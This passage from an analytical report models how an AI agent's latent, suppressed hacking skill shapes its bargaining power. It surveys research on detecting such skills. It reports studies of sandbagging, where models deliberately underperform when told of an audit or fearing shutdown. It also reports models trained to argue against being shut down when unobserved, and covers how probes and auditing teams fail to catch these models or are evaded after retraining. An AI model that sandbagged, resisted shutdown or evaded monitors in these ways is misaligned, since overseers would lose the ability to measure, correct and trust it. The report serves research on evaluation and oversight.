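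Moonshot sought only to reduce the skill. It wanted to keep the model's general programming ability but avoid publishing weights that would push the limits of cyber capability, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%. The released version scored below that, and the version without the cuts would have scored above it.

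The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still far outperformed its predecessor, which suggests much of its skill at exploiting flaws came from general training in coding and long tasks.

The case is much weaker evidence about recoverable skill. The two scores compare two finished models and don't measure how much training would close the gap between them. The filtering also differs from the kind that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, meaning that the company trained an existing model further. Cutting material from that later training doesn't remove anything that K3 had already learned. Part of the missing 9.5 points may be latent skill that a little training might bring out, and the rest may be skill that the model never acquired.

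The realization cost could be close to zero for Moonshot itself. If the company kept the version trained without the cuts, it can run that version at any time.

### How far a test score stands for a usable skill

Several of the recovery figures above are scores on multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer without the relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the hazardous biology test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They trained their own unfiltered model only until it scored about 50%. A model whose score rises from 25% to 46% after further training may have relearned some biology or learned a test-taking trick.

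They guarded against this by dropping every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and by running a separate test in which the model never saw the options together. Directly manipulating the filtered models' internal activity raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly well, but it didn't work on the separate test.

Even an honest score measures knowledge of facts, but a dispute would require practical skill. O'Brien and colleagues note that real misuse may also require abilities such as operating tools. Errors also matter much more in long tasks than in single questions. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps and a single failure ends it. An agent that completes each step 99% of the time succeeds in about 90% of its attempts, but one that completes each step 90% of the time succeeds in only 35%. So A might regain most of its accuracy on individual steps and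 still be a poor attacker.

Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models recovered hidden coding ability after a little fine-tuning, which is the best evidence that working skills can return quickly. But the researchers knew the skill they had hidden was intact, while A's developers may have damaged the skill they were trying to suppress.

### Costs that the laboratory figures leave out

In all these experiments, researchers had the weights, suitable data, idle hardware and nobody trying to stop them. A party to a dispute may lack any of these advantages, and bringing out suppressed capability will then be harder for it than the number of training steps suggests.

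Bringing out suppressed capability first requires access to the model's weights and to hardware. A deployed agent usually can't reach its own weights, and large models need far more hardware than the ones in these studies. Kimi K3.1 Pro has over 400 times as many parameters as the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. At one byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill the memory of more than 20 of the processors they used.

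Data may be harder to obtain than hardware. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues restored knowledge by training on exactly the facts the model had forgotten, but a real party will often not have those facts. The developer may have deleted them, and an agent that has unlearned something may not know what to look for. Training on other material is a partial substitute at best. In the 3-billion-parameter results, it brought the misdirected model to only 0.123.

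Retraining can also harm a model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues found little sign of this, as general usefulness after relearning was usually about as high as before, and often higher. However, they measured usefulness with questions about the invented authors, real authors and the wider world, which don't test whether an agent has become worse at negotiating or following its owner's instructions. Even benign fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, so a firm that restores one skill may also lose restraints it wanted to keep.

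A then has to test whether the restored skill works, which uses up some of the time the dispute allows. Researchers can check a model's answers against a list, but testing a break-in requires a realistic target. If A practises on test networks that differ from B's, it may misjudge its own strength going into the conflict. Practising on B's network would be more informative, but B might notice.

B may also notice the retraining. Hours of unusual activity on a firm's processors, a purchase of specialised data or an agent's sudden absence from its normal work could each reveal it. The laboratory figures don't account for the risk of detection, which could be the greatest drawback of retraining if B responds by repairing its own software or attacking before A is ready.

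## How much suppressed capability adds to bargaining power

A's suppressed skill increases its bargaining power only by the skill's value minus the costs of retraining and the risk that B strikes first. This report's own model, below, calculates that increase by adding a retraining option to Fearon's costly lottery. Its numbers are again illustrative.

### The realization model

A and B dispute some computing capacity worth 1, and nobody uses it until the dispute is over. If talks fail, A can fight at once and win with probability p₀. Or it can first realize its latent capability by retraining, and then win with the higher probability p₁. Conflict costs A an amount c either way. Three more quantities describe the retraining:

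- k is the realization cost in compute, data and work, as a share of what the capacity is worth.
- d is the fraction of the payoff that remains after the delay. If the dispute is over ten days' use of the capacity and retraining takes one day, a tenth of the value is gone before A can fight, so d is 0.9. (For simplicity, the damage from a later conflict shrinks in the same proportion.)
- q is the probability that B attacks before A is ready. A then fights with its old chance of winning and has spent k for nothing.

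A expects p₀ − c from fighting at once. Its disagreement payoff is that amount or the payoff from retraining first, whichever is larger:

max { p₀ − c, (1 − q)d(p₁ − c) + q(p₀ − c) − k }

Subtracting p₀ − c from the second expression shows when retraining pays:

(1 − q)[d(p₁ − c) − (p₀ − c)] > k

The term in square brackets is A's gain from fighting later, when it is stronger, instead of now, and 1 − q is the probability that A reaches that later fight.

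As before, let p₀ = 0.4, p₁ = 0.7 and c = 0.1. A then expects 0.3 from conflict without the skill and 0.6 with it.

| Retraining | k | d | q | Payoff from retraining first | A's disagreement payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, instant and safe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheap | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.442 | 0.442 |
| Costly | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.3 |

When retraining takes only 0.05 off A's payoff, A has an 80% chance of a later payoff of 0.54 and a 20% chance of 0.3. Its expected payoff is 0.492 before that deduction and 0.442 after it. B would estimate A's payoff at 0.3 if it ignored A's latent capability and at 0.6 if it counted that capability in full, and both estimates are off by about 0.15. When retraining would take off much more, A does better to fight at once for 0.3, and its latent capability adds nothing to its bargaining power.

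If retraining takes few resources to begin with, A stops gaining from it when k rises above 0.19, d falls below 0.60, or q rises above 0.79, with the other quantities unchanged. Delay alone can remove the gain. When d is 0.5, a later payoff of 0.6 is worth only the 0.3 that A can have now, so A would gain nothing from retraining even if it took no resources and B could not interrupt it.

The model also assumes that retraining works. If retraining has only a 50% chance of working, and A learns the result only in the conflict, p₁ falls to 0.55 and the payoff in the cheap case falls to 0.334, barely more than A gets by fighting at once. The probability that B attacks is also fixed in the model, although B would really decide based on what A is doing.

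Overlooking a latent skill is less dangerous than overlooking one that is ready for use. If B thinks A has no usable skill, it will concede up to 0.5. An A whose skill is ready needs 0.6, so no deal is possible. An A whose skill is easy to restore by retraining needs only 0.442, so a deal is possible, but the talks can still fail if B offers less than that. Hammond and colleagues point to a classic result that even a buyer and a seller cannot be sure of an efficient trade when neither knows how much the other values the goods.

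### Stakes, time and a rival that also improves

Because k is a share of the value in dispute, the same retraining cost gives a smaller k when more is at stake. Retraining that costs $50,000 gives a k of 0.05 in a dispute over $1 million and 0.2 in one over $250,000. A latent skill could therefore strengthen A only in its largest disputes.

Time has a similar effect. Suppose retraining takes a day and the other figures stay as in the cheap case. If the capacity is available for 100 days, d is 0.99 and A's disagreement payoff is 0.485. If it is available for two days, d is 0.5 and the payoff is back at 0.3. B can safely ignore the skill in a dispute that ends within minutes, because there is no time to retrain.

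But a long dispute also gives B time to improve, and B may have latent capability of its own. So p₁ should be A's chance of winning after both sides have improved as much as they can. In the cheap case, retraining first is better than fighting at once only if A's chance stays above about 0.5 despite B's improvement. If B fully offsets A's gain, A's chance returns to 0.4 and retraining first yields 0.226, which is less than A would get by fighting at once. An agent that counts only its own latent capability will overestimate its power, and if both agents do this, each may reject every deal the other would accept.

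### Identical weights on different hardware

Suppose two firms run agents with the same weights, and each has a dispute with B over ten days' use of some computing capacity. The first firm has idle processors and can retrain its agent in a day. The second has to rent processors at a high price, which raises k from 0.05 to 0.2. It also needs four days, which lowers d from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises q from 0.2 to 0.5. These are the figures for cheap and costly retraining, so the first agent's disagreement payoff is 0.442 and the second's is 0.3.

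B could not tell the two agents apart by inspecting their weights, however thoroughly. B can learn from the weights what training could bring out, but bargaining power also depends on who holds them. Rivals can easily end up with the same weights if they use an open-weight model, which anyone may download. Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro as its most capable open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

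Hardware also affects what a model can do, even without retraining. A model that works on a task for longer uses more test-time compute, which researchers usually count in tokens, the short pieces of text it processes. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much extra test-time compute helps with hacking tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it could do tasks that take about 4 hours. For the best current models, the same increase raised the task length from about 2 hours to 14. One simulated attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

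AISI also tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical skill to get this gain. The firm with fewer processors may therefore have a lower p₀ as well as a higher realization cost.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about stolen weights. If a model needs a lot of computation per task to perform well, a thief still has to pay for that computation, and running the model as widely as companies run leading models would cost much more than training it did. Richer users would also get better answers from the same model. Ord's rough rule is that increasing computation per task a hundredfold helps about as much as increasing initial training computation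 25-fold. But the same processors can then run only a hundredth as many copies at once, so an agent with limited hardware has to choose between attacking in many places and thinking hard about one.

The advantage has limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues that returns diminish and that performance stops improving past a certain number of tokens. AISI found no such plateau in its simulated attacks, but returns still diminished, with each tenfold increase in tokens adding about the same amount. At that rate, doubling the hardware brings only about 30% of the gain from increasing it tenfold. On a set of healthcare tasks, every model reached a plateau within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to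 see if it succeeds. Hardware should therefore matter more in a contest of break-ins than in one that depends on, for example, predicting how a regulator will react.

B can easily misjudge A if it tests a copy of A with a different amount of test-time compute from what A would have in a conflict. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that testers report capability as a function of test-time compute rather than as a single score. With such a report, B could look up how A performs with the compute it would have in a conflict, but B would still have to find out how much that is.

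### When the threat to retrain is enough

The best argument that latent capability is real power is that A may never have to develop the skill. If k and q are low and d is close to 1, A's payoff from retraining first is close to the 0.6 it would get with the skill ready. B knows this, so it has good reason to offer A better terms for not retraining.

Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, worked out this argument for states that could build nuclear weapons. When building is neither too expensive nor likely to provoke a preventive war, the rival immediately offers concessions that match what the weapons programme would be worth. The potential builder accepts, and it keeps to the deal because the concessions continue only as long as it doesn't build. The two states share the money saved by not building weapons.

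When retraining uses few resources, B expects 0.244 if talks fail and A starts retraining, because B has a 20% chance of getting 0.5 by attacking early and an 80% chance of getting 0.18 later. B would therefore concede a share of up to 0.756 to avoid this, and A would accept any share above 0.442. The range of acceptable deals is wider than when the alternative is a conflict without retraining, because delay and retraining waste value that a deal would save.

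A's place in that range depends on how the two negotiate. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, analysed a game in which one side makes a single demand and the other must accept it or fight. If the side making the demand knows the other's payoffs, it asks for the most the other will concede. A would therefore get 0.756 if it made the demand and 0.442 if B did. Sechser warns that bargaining models are very sensitive to small changes in such rules. In his game, when both sides are fully informed, greater power makes the demand larger but no more likely to succeed.

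Concessions may also have to continue. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a political scientist's blog post on an earlier version of Spaniel's model, stresses that the rival makes concessions in every period because the state can still build. A could similarly expect something from B in each new dispute without ever restoring the skill. But if building costs too little, the rival gains more from attacking than from conceding. The cost has to be low enough to make the threat believable and high enough that the state would rather not build. A low k therefore helps A only if it doesn't also raise q.

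### Why the threat may fail

The best opposing argument relies on d and q. Training methods and hardware may get cheaper, but that directly lowers only k. Even if k fell to zero in the costly case, A would get 0.33 from retraining, which is just 0.03 more than it would get from fighting at once. The rest of the skill's value is lost because the capacity is worth less by the time A is ready, or because B has already attacked.

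This argument is strong for disputes between automated agents that act within seconds, or over something that soon loses its value. It is weaker when two firms argue for months over a long contract, since a day of retraining delays them little. Faster training helps A in both kinds of dispute, because it raises d and gives B less time to attack.

### When a better alternative changes the deal

Even when retraining would be worthwhile, it may not change what A gets from a deal. If a party has to leave the negotiation to take its alternative, that alternative is called an outside option, and it affects the deal only if it is worth more than the share the party would otherwise get. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, argue that it is a mistake in such cases to assume that each party receives its disagreement payoff and the two split the rest equally, as in the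 Nash bargaining solution.

*On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* (Wickelgren, 2004) illustrates the difference with a mining dispute. A miner promised to restore the topsoil on a farmer's land, which would cost the miner $30,000 but is worth only $8,000 to the farmer. A court gives the farmer the right to insist on the work. If the two split the gain equally, the miner would pay the farmer $19,000 to drop the demand. But once the miner offers $8,000, the farmer gains nothing by insisting, because doing the work would end the bargaining. The miner knows this, and so never has to offer more.

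A decisive conflict between A and B is also an outside option, because it settles who gets the capacity. In the standard model without outside options, two parties take turns making offers. The lecture slides *ECO2030* (Osborne, 2018) show that if both parties value a payoff one round later at a fraction δ of its present worth, the one that makes the first offer gets a share of 1/(1 + δ). This is close to one half when delays between offers are short. A and B would then split the capacity about equally, unless one of them could do better by fighting.

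| A's skill | A expects from conflict | B expects from conflict | A's share if they split the gain equally | A's share if conflict is an outside option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent, or too costly to restore | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Latent and cheap to restore | 0.442 | 0.244 | 0.599 | 0.5 |
| Ready for use | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If A and B split the gain equally, a latent skill that takes few resources to realize gives A two-thirds of the benefit of a ready one. If conflict is an outside option, the latent skill adds nothing, because A would not give up a share of 0.5 for an alternative worth 0.442. Retraining during the talks doesn't help either. B would have to offer A 0.6 once A was ready, but the delay, the risk of attack and the resources used to realize the skill would again reduce that to 0.442 on average.

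A latent skill can still protect a party that would otherwise do badly. In the standard model, a more patient party gets a larger share, so suppose A is impatient and would get only 0.35. If retraining took few resources, A could credibly refuse anything below 0.442, and B would have to offer that much.

Binmore and colleagues tested the principle in an experiment. According to Wickelgren, the participants were London School of Economics students who had never studied bargaining theory. The principle predicted their deals much better than an equal split of the gain did. This is good evidence about people in a simple game with known payoffs, but AI agents trained on human negotiations might have learned to split the difference instead.

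The principle also depends on what kind of conflict A threatens. Wickelgren contrasts the topsoil case with a contract for monthly coal deliveries. The seller can keep delivering unwanted coal, and earning from it, while negotiating an end to the contract. This inside option improves the seller's bargaining position even if the seller would never choose it permanently. A's restored skill would improve its position in the same way if A could use it to slow B's systems a little each day until the two agreed. But A would have to restore the skill first, so B could ignore the threat for as long as retraining was not worthwhile for A.

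Osborne compares outside options with a model in which chance may end the talks after any rejected offer. In the chance model, a better conflict payoff always raises a party's share, even if that party would never choose conflict. When the chance of breakdown is small, the parties split the gain from agreement equally. This model would apply to A and B if an automated defence could mistake a harmless probe for an attack and start a conflict that neither had chosen. But A's latent skill would matter fully only if A also had time to retrain after the breakdown.

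The principle assumes that a party cannot leave the moment the other side rejects its offer, and Osborne notes that without this assumption the game has several possible outcomes. Wickelgren reports Shaked's observation that the assumption suits face-to-face talks better than negotiations by phone or computer, where a party can switch to another deal before hearing a counter-offer. Agents such as A and B negotiate by computer, so the principle may not apply to a skill that A can use instantly. It is more likely to apply to a latent skill, because B can make another offer while A retrains.

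## Whether weights reveal more than observed performance

A copy of A's weights seems more useful to B than watching A perform. With the weights, B could run the model on every test A has taken and then look for skills those tests don't bring out.

The statistician David Blackwell made this reasoning exact in the early 1950s by comparing experiments that give evidence about the same unknown fact. Here that fact is whether A's skill at breaking in is ready for use, suppressed or absent. Suppose B, using only what it finds in the weights, could generate test results with the same probabilities as A's real ones, whichever of the three is true. Watching A then gives B a degraded version of the evidence it would get by inspecting the weights. Blackwell proved that in this case a decision-maker who inspects can do at least as well on average as one who watches, whatever it has to decide and whatever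 it believed beforehand, because it can ignore the extra information.

The theorem also implies that if B can't reproduce A's performance from the weights, watching A would help B more than inspecting the weights for at least one decision. B can reproduce the performance only if the weights are authentic and B has the same tools, computing power and test conditions as A. The theorem assumes that B interprets the evidence correctly and that A doesn't react to the inspection.

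### Whether B can reproduce A's performance

Authenticity is the hardest condition to meet. B can check that two files are identical by comparing their digital fingerprints, but it would have to rely on A for the fingerprint of the model A really runs. B could also give the same prompts to the copy and to A. Matching answers would be good evidence that the same model produced both, though A could switch to another model before a conflict. B would have better evidence if it could read the weights from the machine that runs A, or if a company both sides trust hosted A, but A's firm might still keep a stronger model offline.

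B might ask for A's training data and repeat the training to see whether it gets the same weights. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, found that repeating a short fine-tuning run gave identical weights on the same machine but not on a different one. So a mismatch between B's weights and A's wouldn't show that A's firm had lied.

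Performance is harder to fake than weights in one respect, because performing well requires access to both a strong model and enough hardware to run it. A weak agent A can give B a copy of a strong open-weight model without having the hardware to run it. The hardware used in a performance may belong to someone else, but B still learns that A was able to get access to it once.

The weights also leave out A's tools and organisation. Suppose A breaks into 40% of the test networks when 50 copies of it share their findings and use a scanning program, while a single copy without the program breaks into 10%. If B has only the weights, it will measure 10%, and it would have learned more by watching A. B can also underestimate A if it has less computing power than A. In AISI's hacking tests, one model could complete tasks about six times as long when it had 20 times as many tokens.

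Even small differences in test conditions can change how a model behaves. Soopal and colleagues trained eight models to fail school maths problems whenever the prompt contained a phrase announcing an external audit. With the prompt they had used to check the models during construction, the phrase lowered accuracy by 40 to 84.5 percentage points. With a shorter prompt that left out the instructions to reason step by step and to put the answer in a set format, the phrase never changed accuracy by more than 10 points. An inspector could therefore run the right weights and still see behaviour quite different from the model's behaviour elsewhere.

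### What A's performance shows and hides

A's test results put only a lower limit on its ability. If A breaks into 30 out of 100 test networks, it can break into networks like those 30 with the same tools and time. Its failures on the other 70 don't show that it can't break into them, because it may have lacked a good prompt, refused the task or failed on purpose.

Failing on purpose is called sandbagging. According to *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models can underperform when a prompt leads them to believe that high capability will result in unlearning or shutdown. That paper's own experiments used prompts that heightened models' awareness of being tested, and the models underperformed more. The exception was writing code, where models stated in their reasoning that they meant to underperform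 but then produced correct code. Since breaking into networks involves a lot of code, A might struggle to fake weakness if it only decides to do so during the test. Training can hide coding skill more thoroughly, as the locked models in *The Elicitation Game* show.

Some sandbagging could be detected from a model's test score alone. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies a method neuropsychologists use to catch people faking an impairment. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right by guessing. Guessing would produce a score of 10 or lower well under once in a thousand attempts, so a person with that score probably knows many of the answers and avoids them. However, small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions whatever the options were, rather than avoiding the right answers, which gives about the same score as guessing.

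Having a copy helps B to some extent, because B can choose the prompts and repeat a test thousands of times. But a copy of a sandbagging model also sandbags. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether investigators could detect this. A red team prepared five versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team then had 160 hours of work to find those two by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers.

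The sandbaggers were hardest to catch when the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model's real answers, because their mistakes then looked natural. Soopal and colleagues likewise found that a detector that reads only a model's answers can stop working once someone retrains the model to evade it. The contest involved one blue team and very few models, so it doesn't give an error rate. The red team also built its models to deceive, and sandbagging that arises by accident may be easier to spot. But if A's firm wanted A to look weak, it would have the same motive as the red team.

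### Reading the weights and internal activity

The weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, so researchers mostly study activations, the values a network computes as it processes an input. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property of the model from its activations. The blue team's deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks and worked better than reading transcripts. But the probes also wrongly flagged honest models that the red team had given harmless habits, such as using double negatives.

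Soopal and colleagues found a more basic problem, which was that a probe they had trained to detect sandbagging had learned to recognise fine-tuning instead. It perfectly distinguished a sandbagging model from the model they had made it from, but it also flagged at least 99% of the examples from two harmless fine-tuned versions. They then trained probes to distinguish sandbaggers from honest models with similar fine-tuning. These probes met the researchers' accuracy standard on only one of five new training runs, or two of five when the training data included three kinds of honest model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites similar evidence that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

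Almost every deployed agent is a fine-tuned model, so B learns little if its probe detects only fine-tuning. To learn more, B would need models that it knows are honest and that A's developer fine-tuned in much the same way as A.

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) looks for the suppressed knowledge itself. It records a model's activations on questions about a subject, such as Harry Potter, and subtracts the activations on the same questions with the identifying names removed. The difference should contain only what the model adds when it recognises the subject. Across many questions, these differences should point in roughly the same direction if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't.

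The best of these measures separated Harry Potter from invented authors in all ten models Peleg and colleagues tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Predicting how easily knowledge returns after unlearning was harder. Across about 45 unlearned models, those with more scattered activations tended to reveal less when an attacker put examples in the prompt, with a moderate rank correlation of about −0.5, but the direction of the relationship depended on the kind of attack. None of the four attacks involved retraining, the kind B cares about most. B would also need to adapt the method somewhat to look for a skill, because a skill such as breaking into networks has no name to remove from a question.

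Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself may be more informative. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning. They also examined public models that had unlearned computer security knowledge, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If A's developer started from an open-weight model, B could download the original and make such a comparison. If the developer started from a private model, B would have to ask for that model too. The forget-retain alignment gap, which predicts how much an unlearned model will relearn, also requires the original model.

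B should not take a large internal change as proof that unlearning has removed the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 unlearning methods by how they changed a measure of each weight's influence on the model's predictions. Methods that performed similarly on tests of forgetting could produce very different internal changes. In one 8-billion-parameter model, representation misdirection changed this measure by about 7% on hazardous text, while three other methods changed it by less than 0.1%. Ataee and Triantafillou treat a large change as evidence that unlearning altered the model, but not that it removed the knowledge.

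A full explanation of how a network works would settle such questions, but researchers are putting less effort into seeking one. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete understanding of its models' mechanisms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that the team had shifted over the previous year towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. A complete account has proven difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text have been more successful. Anthropic runs monitors that use such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

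*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these translation tools. One network describes an activation in words, another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic applied the tool to Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was in a test without mentioning this in its answers. If B found the same in A, it would have a reason to distrust A's low scores. But the training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so B would need to confirm them by other means. Both networks start as copies of the model under study, so B would have to train a new pair for A.

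### Training a copy as a test

B can train a copy of A on examples of the skill and see how quickly it improves, which avoids having to interpret A's internals. The early evidence for this approach came from password-locked models, in which Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that a few demonstrations were often enough to unlock a hidden skill. *The Elicitation Game* then tested models with a stronger lock that combined a password with circuit breaking. Steering the models' activations failed even on the multiple-choice questions where prompting worked, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

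Taylor and colleagues' contest supports that advice. After the blue team submitted its first set of answers, it got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. One correct demonstration of the test task fully restored the performance of every sandbagger. The team found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because training sometimes improved honest models too.

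B would have less trouble with these false alarms than the blue team did, because it doesn't need to know whether A underperformed on purpose. If one example greatly improves an honest model, that model also has latent capability, which B should take into account. The results may still be too encouraging because, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag to pursue their own goals.

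The training has to match the conditions in which the model does badly. In the contest, training the sandbagging models on tasks where they already performed normally did not restore their hidden skills. Soopal and colleagues trained one of their models on 50 correct maths solutions without the phrase that announces an audit, and its accuracy on problems with the phrase fell from 4% to 1%. In a small earlier trial with another model, training on examples that included the phrase raised accuracy from 4% to 24%. B should therefore train the copy on the same kinds of prompts that produced A's low scores.

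B's examples also limit what B can find. If A's best way of breaking in is unlike any of them, training A to imitate them may bring out a weaker version of the skill, and the test result would then be only another lower limit on A's ability.

Too much training creates the opposite problem, since almost any model will eventually learn what the examples teach. Kane, Jiao and colleagues deal with this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* by letting only a small, random share of the trainable parameters change. They train a model for 100 steps on obvious examples of some behaviour, such as flattering the user. Every ten steps, another model scores how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. They then repeat the training with all the trainable parameters free to change, and compare the final scores:

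Recovered elicitability = score with a limited share of parameters ÷ score with all of them

A model that already has the behaviour should come close to its full score when only a few parameters can change, while a model that lacks it should need more. If too few can change, neither model learns anything, and if too many can, both learn the behaviour and the difference disappears. The researchers therefore try changing several different shares of the parameters and compare the results with a control, either a model without the behaviour or a set of examples of an unrelated behaviour.

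The researchers first built five 8-billion-parameter models, each with a bad habit that appeared only when its instructions stated that nobody would review its answers. The habits included flattery, leaving out risks and arguing against being shut down. Ten ways of manipulating the prompts failed to distinguish these models from five controls. Training 5% of the parameters on 450 examples, without the special instructions, distinguished each model from its control.

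The method also worked on seven 14-billion-parameter models from another research group, using examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour, but the researchers had chosen models that clearly showed their behaviours. In an ordinary open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the method picked out a rare tendency to claim falsely that it had run code. With 5% of the parameters, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. Runs on the 8-billion-parameter models took 14 to 89 minutes on one data-centre processor, so B could run many such tests on a small model.

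These experiments tested behaviours rather than skills. Even the control models could flatter a user, and the test measured how readily they came to do it. B faces a similar problem if A's developers only trained A to refuse. But if B wants to know whether A can break into networks at all, excess description length is closer to what B needs, because it measures how much a model has to learn. Kane and colleagues don't establish how often their method misses a hidden behaviour or finds one that isn't there, and they didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method also requires an inspector to already have examples of the behaviour it is looking for.

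### Predicting how much training A would need

B could estimate how many examples it would take to restore A's skill by training a copy of A many times on different amounts of data, but B may lack the data or the time. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Je and Raffel, 2025) predicts this number from 32 labelled examples without fine-tuning the model on the task.

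For each example, Je and Raffel calculated the direction the weights would have to move to improve the model's answer. If these directions are similar, one change to the weights helps with many examples, and a little training should improve the model a lot. If they conflict, the model probably needs more data. Je and Raffel got the best predictions by using only the examples the model was least confident about.

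They convert the similarity into a predicted learning curve, which runs from the model's initial accuracy to the best it can reach with up to 5,000 examples. The area under the curve lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the model learns from fewer examples. The number of examples is on a logarithmic scale, so 70 is about halfway to 5,000. Training on 70 examples should give about 84% of the possible improvement if the predicted area is 0.8, but only about 6% if it is 0.2.

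On 30 specialised tasks in fields such as law and medicine, the average error in the predicted area was 8.6%. B can't rely on A's initial test scores, because in these experiments tasks with similar starting accuracy could need very different amounts of training, from a few dozen examples to thousands.

Je and Raffel worked with ordinary tasks, and a suppressed skill may follow a different pattern because training has pushed the model away from the right answers. Their method also needs other tasks with known learning curves to calibrate the predictions. Even with an accurate prediction of the number of examples needed, B wouldn't know whether A could obtain them or had the hardware to train on them before the dispute ended.

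### From a detected skill to an offer

Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to have a latent skill or to lack it. A behaves the same in both cases, so watching A leaves the probability at 50%. B then tests for the skill by training a copy of A, and the test is right 90% of the time whether or not A has the skill. Out of 100 agents like A, 50 would have the skill, and 45 of those would test positive. Five of the 50 without the skill would also test positive. If A tests positive, the probability that it has the skill is therefore 45 out of 50, or 90%.

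Now suppose that only a third of agents could realize the skill in time, because the others lack the hardware or data, and that this fraction is the same for agents with and without the skill. The chance that A could use the skill against B is then 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.3. If B uses 0.9 as its estimate, it is right about A's weights but overestimates its chance of facing a strong rival by a factor of three.

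B can lose more from the mistake than it gains from the inspection. As before, B makes one final offer, either 0.6 or 0.3. Offering 0.6 leaves B with 0.4, while offering 0.3 leaves it with 0.7 if A is weak and 0.2 if A is strong and fights. The high offer is better for B only if the chance that A is strong exceeds 0.6. For simplicity, A counts as strong if it can realize its skill in time, and retraining does not reduce its payoff.

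| What B knows, besides A's behaviour | B's average payoff | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.617 | 17% |
| Whether A could retrain in time | 0.617 | 17% |
| The test result, correctly discounted | 0.617 | 17% |
| The test result, which B mistakes for usable strength | 0.542 | 2% |
| The test result and whether A could retrain in time | 0.642 | 2% |

The test alone doesn't help B, because the chance that A is strong never rises above 0.3 and the low offer is best whatever the result. Knowing only whether A could retrain in time doesn't help either, because half of the agents that could retrain have no skill to restore. B gains only from having both pieces of information, which let it reserve the high offer for an A that tests positive and could retrain in time. If B mistakes a positive test result for usable strength, it does worse than if it had never inspected A. This loss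 is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which assumes that decision-makers draw the right conclusions from their evidence.

The test would become useful on its own if more than two-thirds of agents could realize the skill in time, since 0.9 × ⅔ is 0.6. If all of them could, the test would raise B's average payoff from 0.45 to 0.525. More than two-thirds might well manage it in a dispute that lasts for months between two firms with plenty of hardware. In a dispute that ends within a day, few agents may be able to retrain, and B would do better to check A's hardware before inspecting A's weights in detail.

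Inspection also adds little if A already shows everything it can do. B might even underestimate what A can do with its tools if it trusted its own tests of the bare model over A's record.

When B mistakes a latent skill for a usable one, it offers more than it needs to, but the chance of conflict falls from 17% to 2% because almost every strong A gets an offer it can accept. If B instead ignores a skill that A can restore in time, it offers too little and they fight. B may therefore prefer to overestimate A if it expects a conflict to be very destructive.

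## Why an agent might hide, show or realize latent capability

B usually needs A's consent to inspect A's weights. If strong agents gain by proving their strength, a refusal should make B suspect that A is weak.

### When silence means weakness

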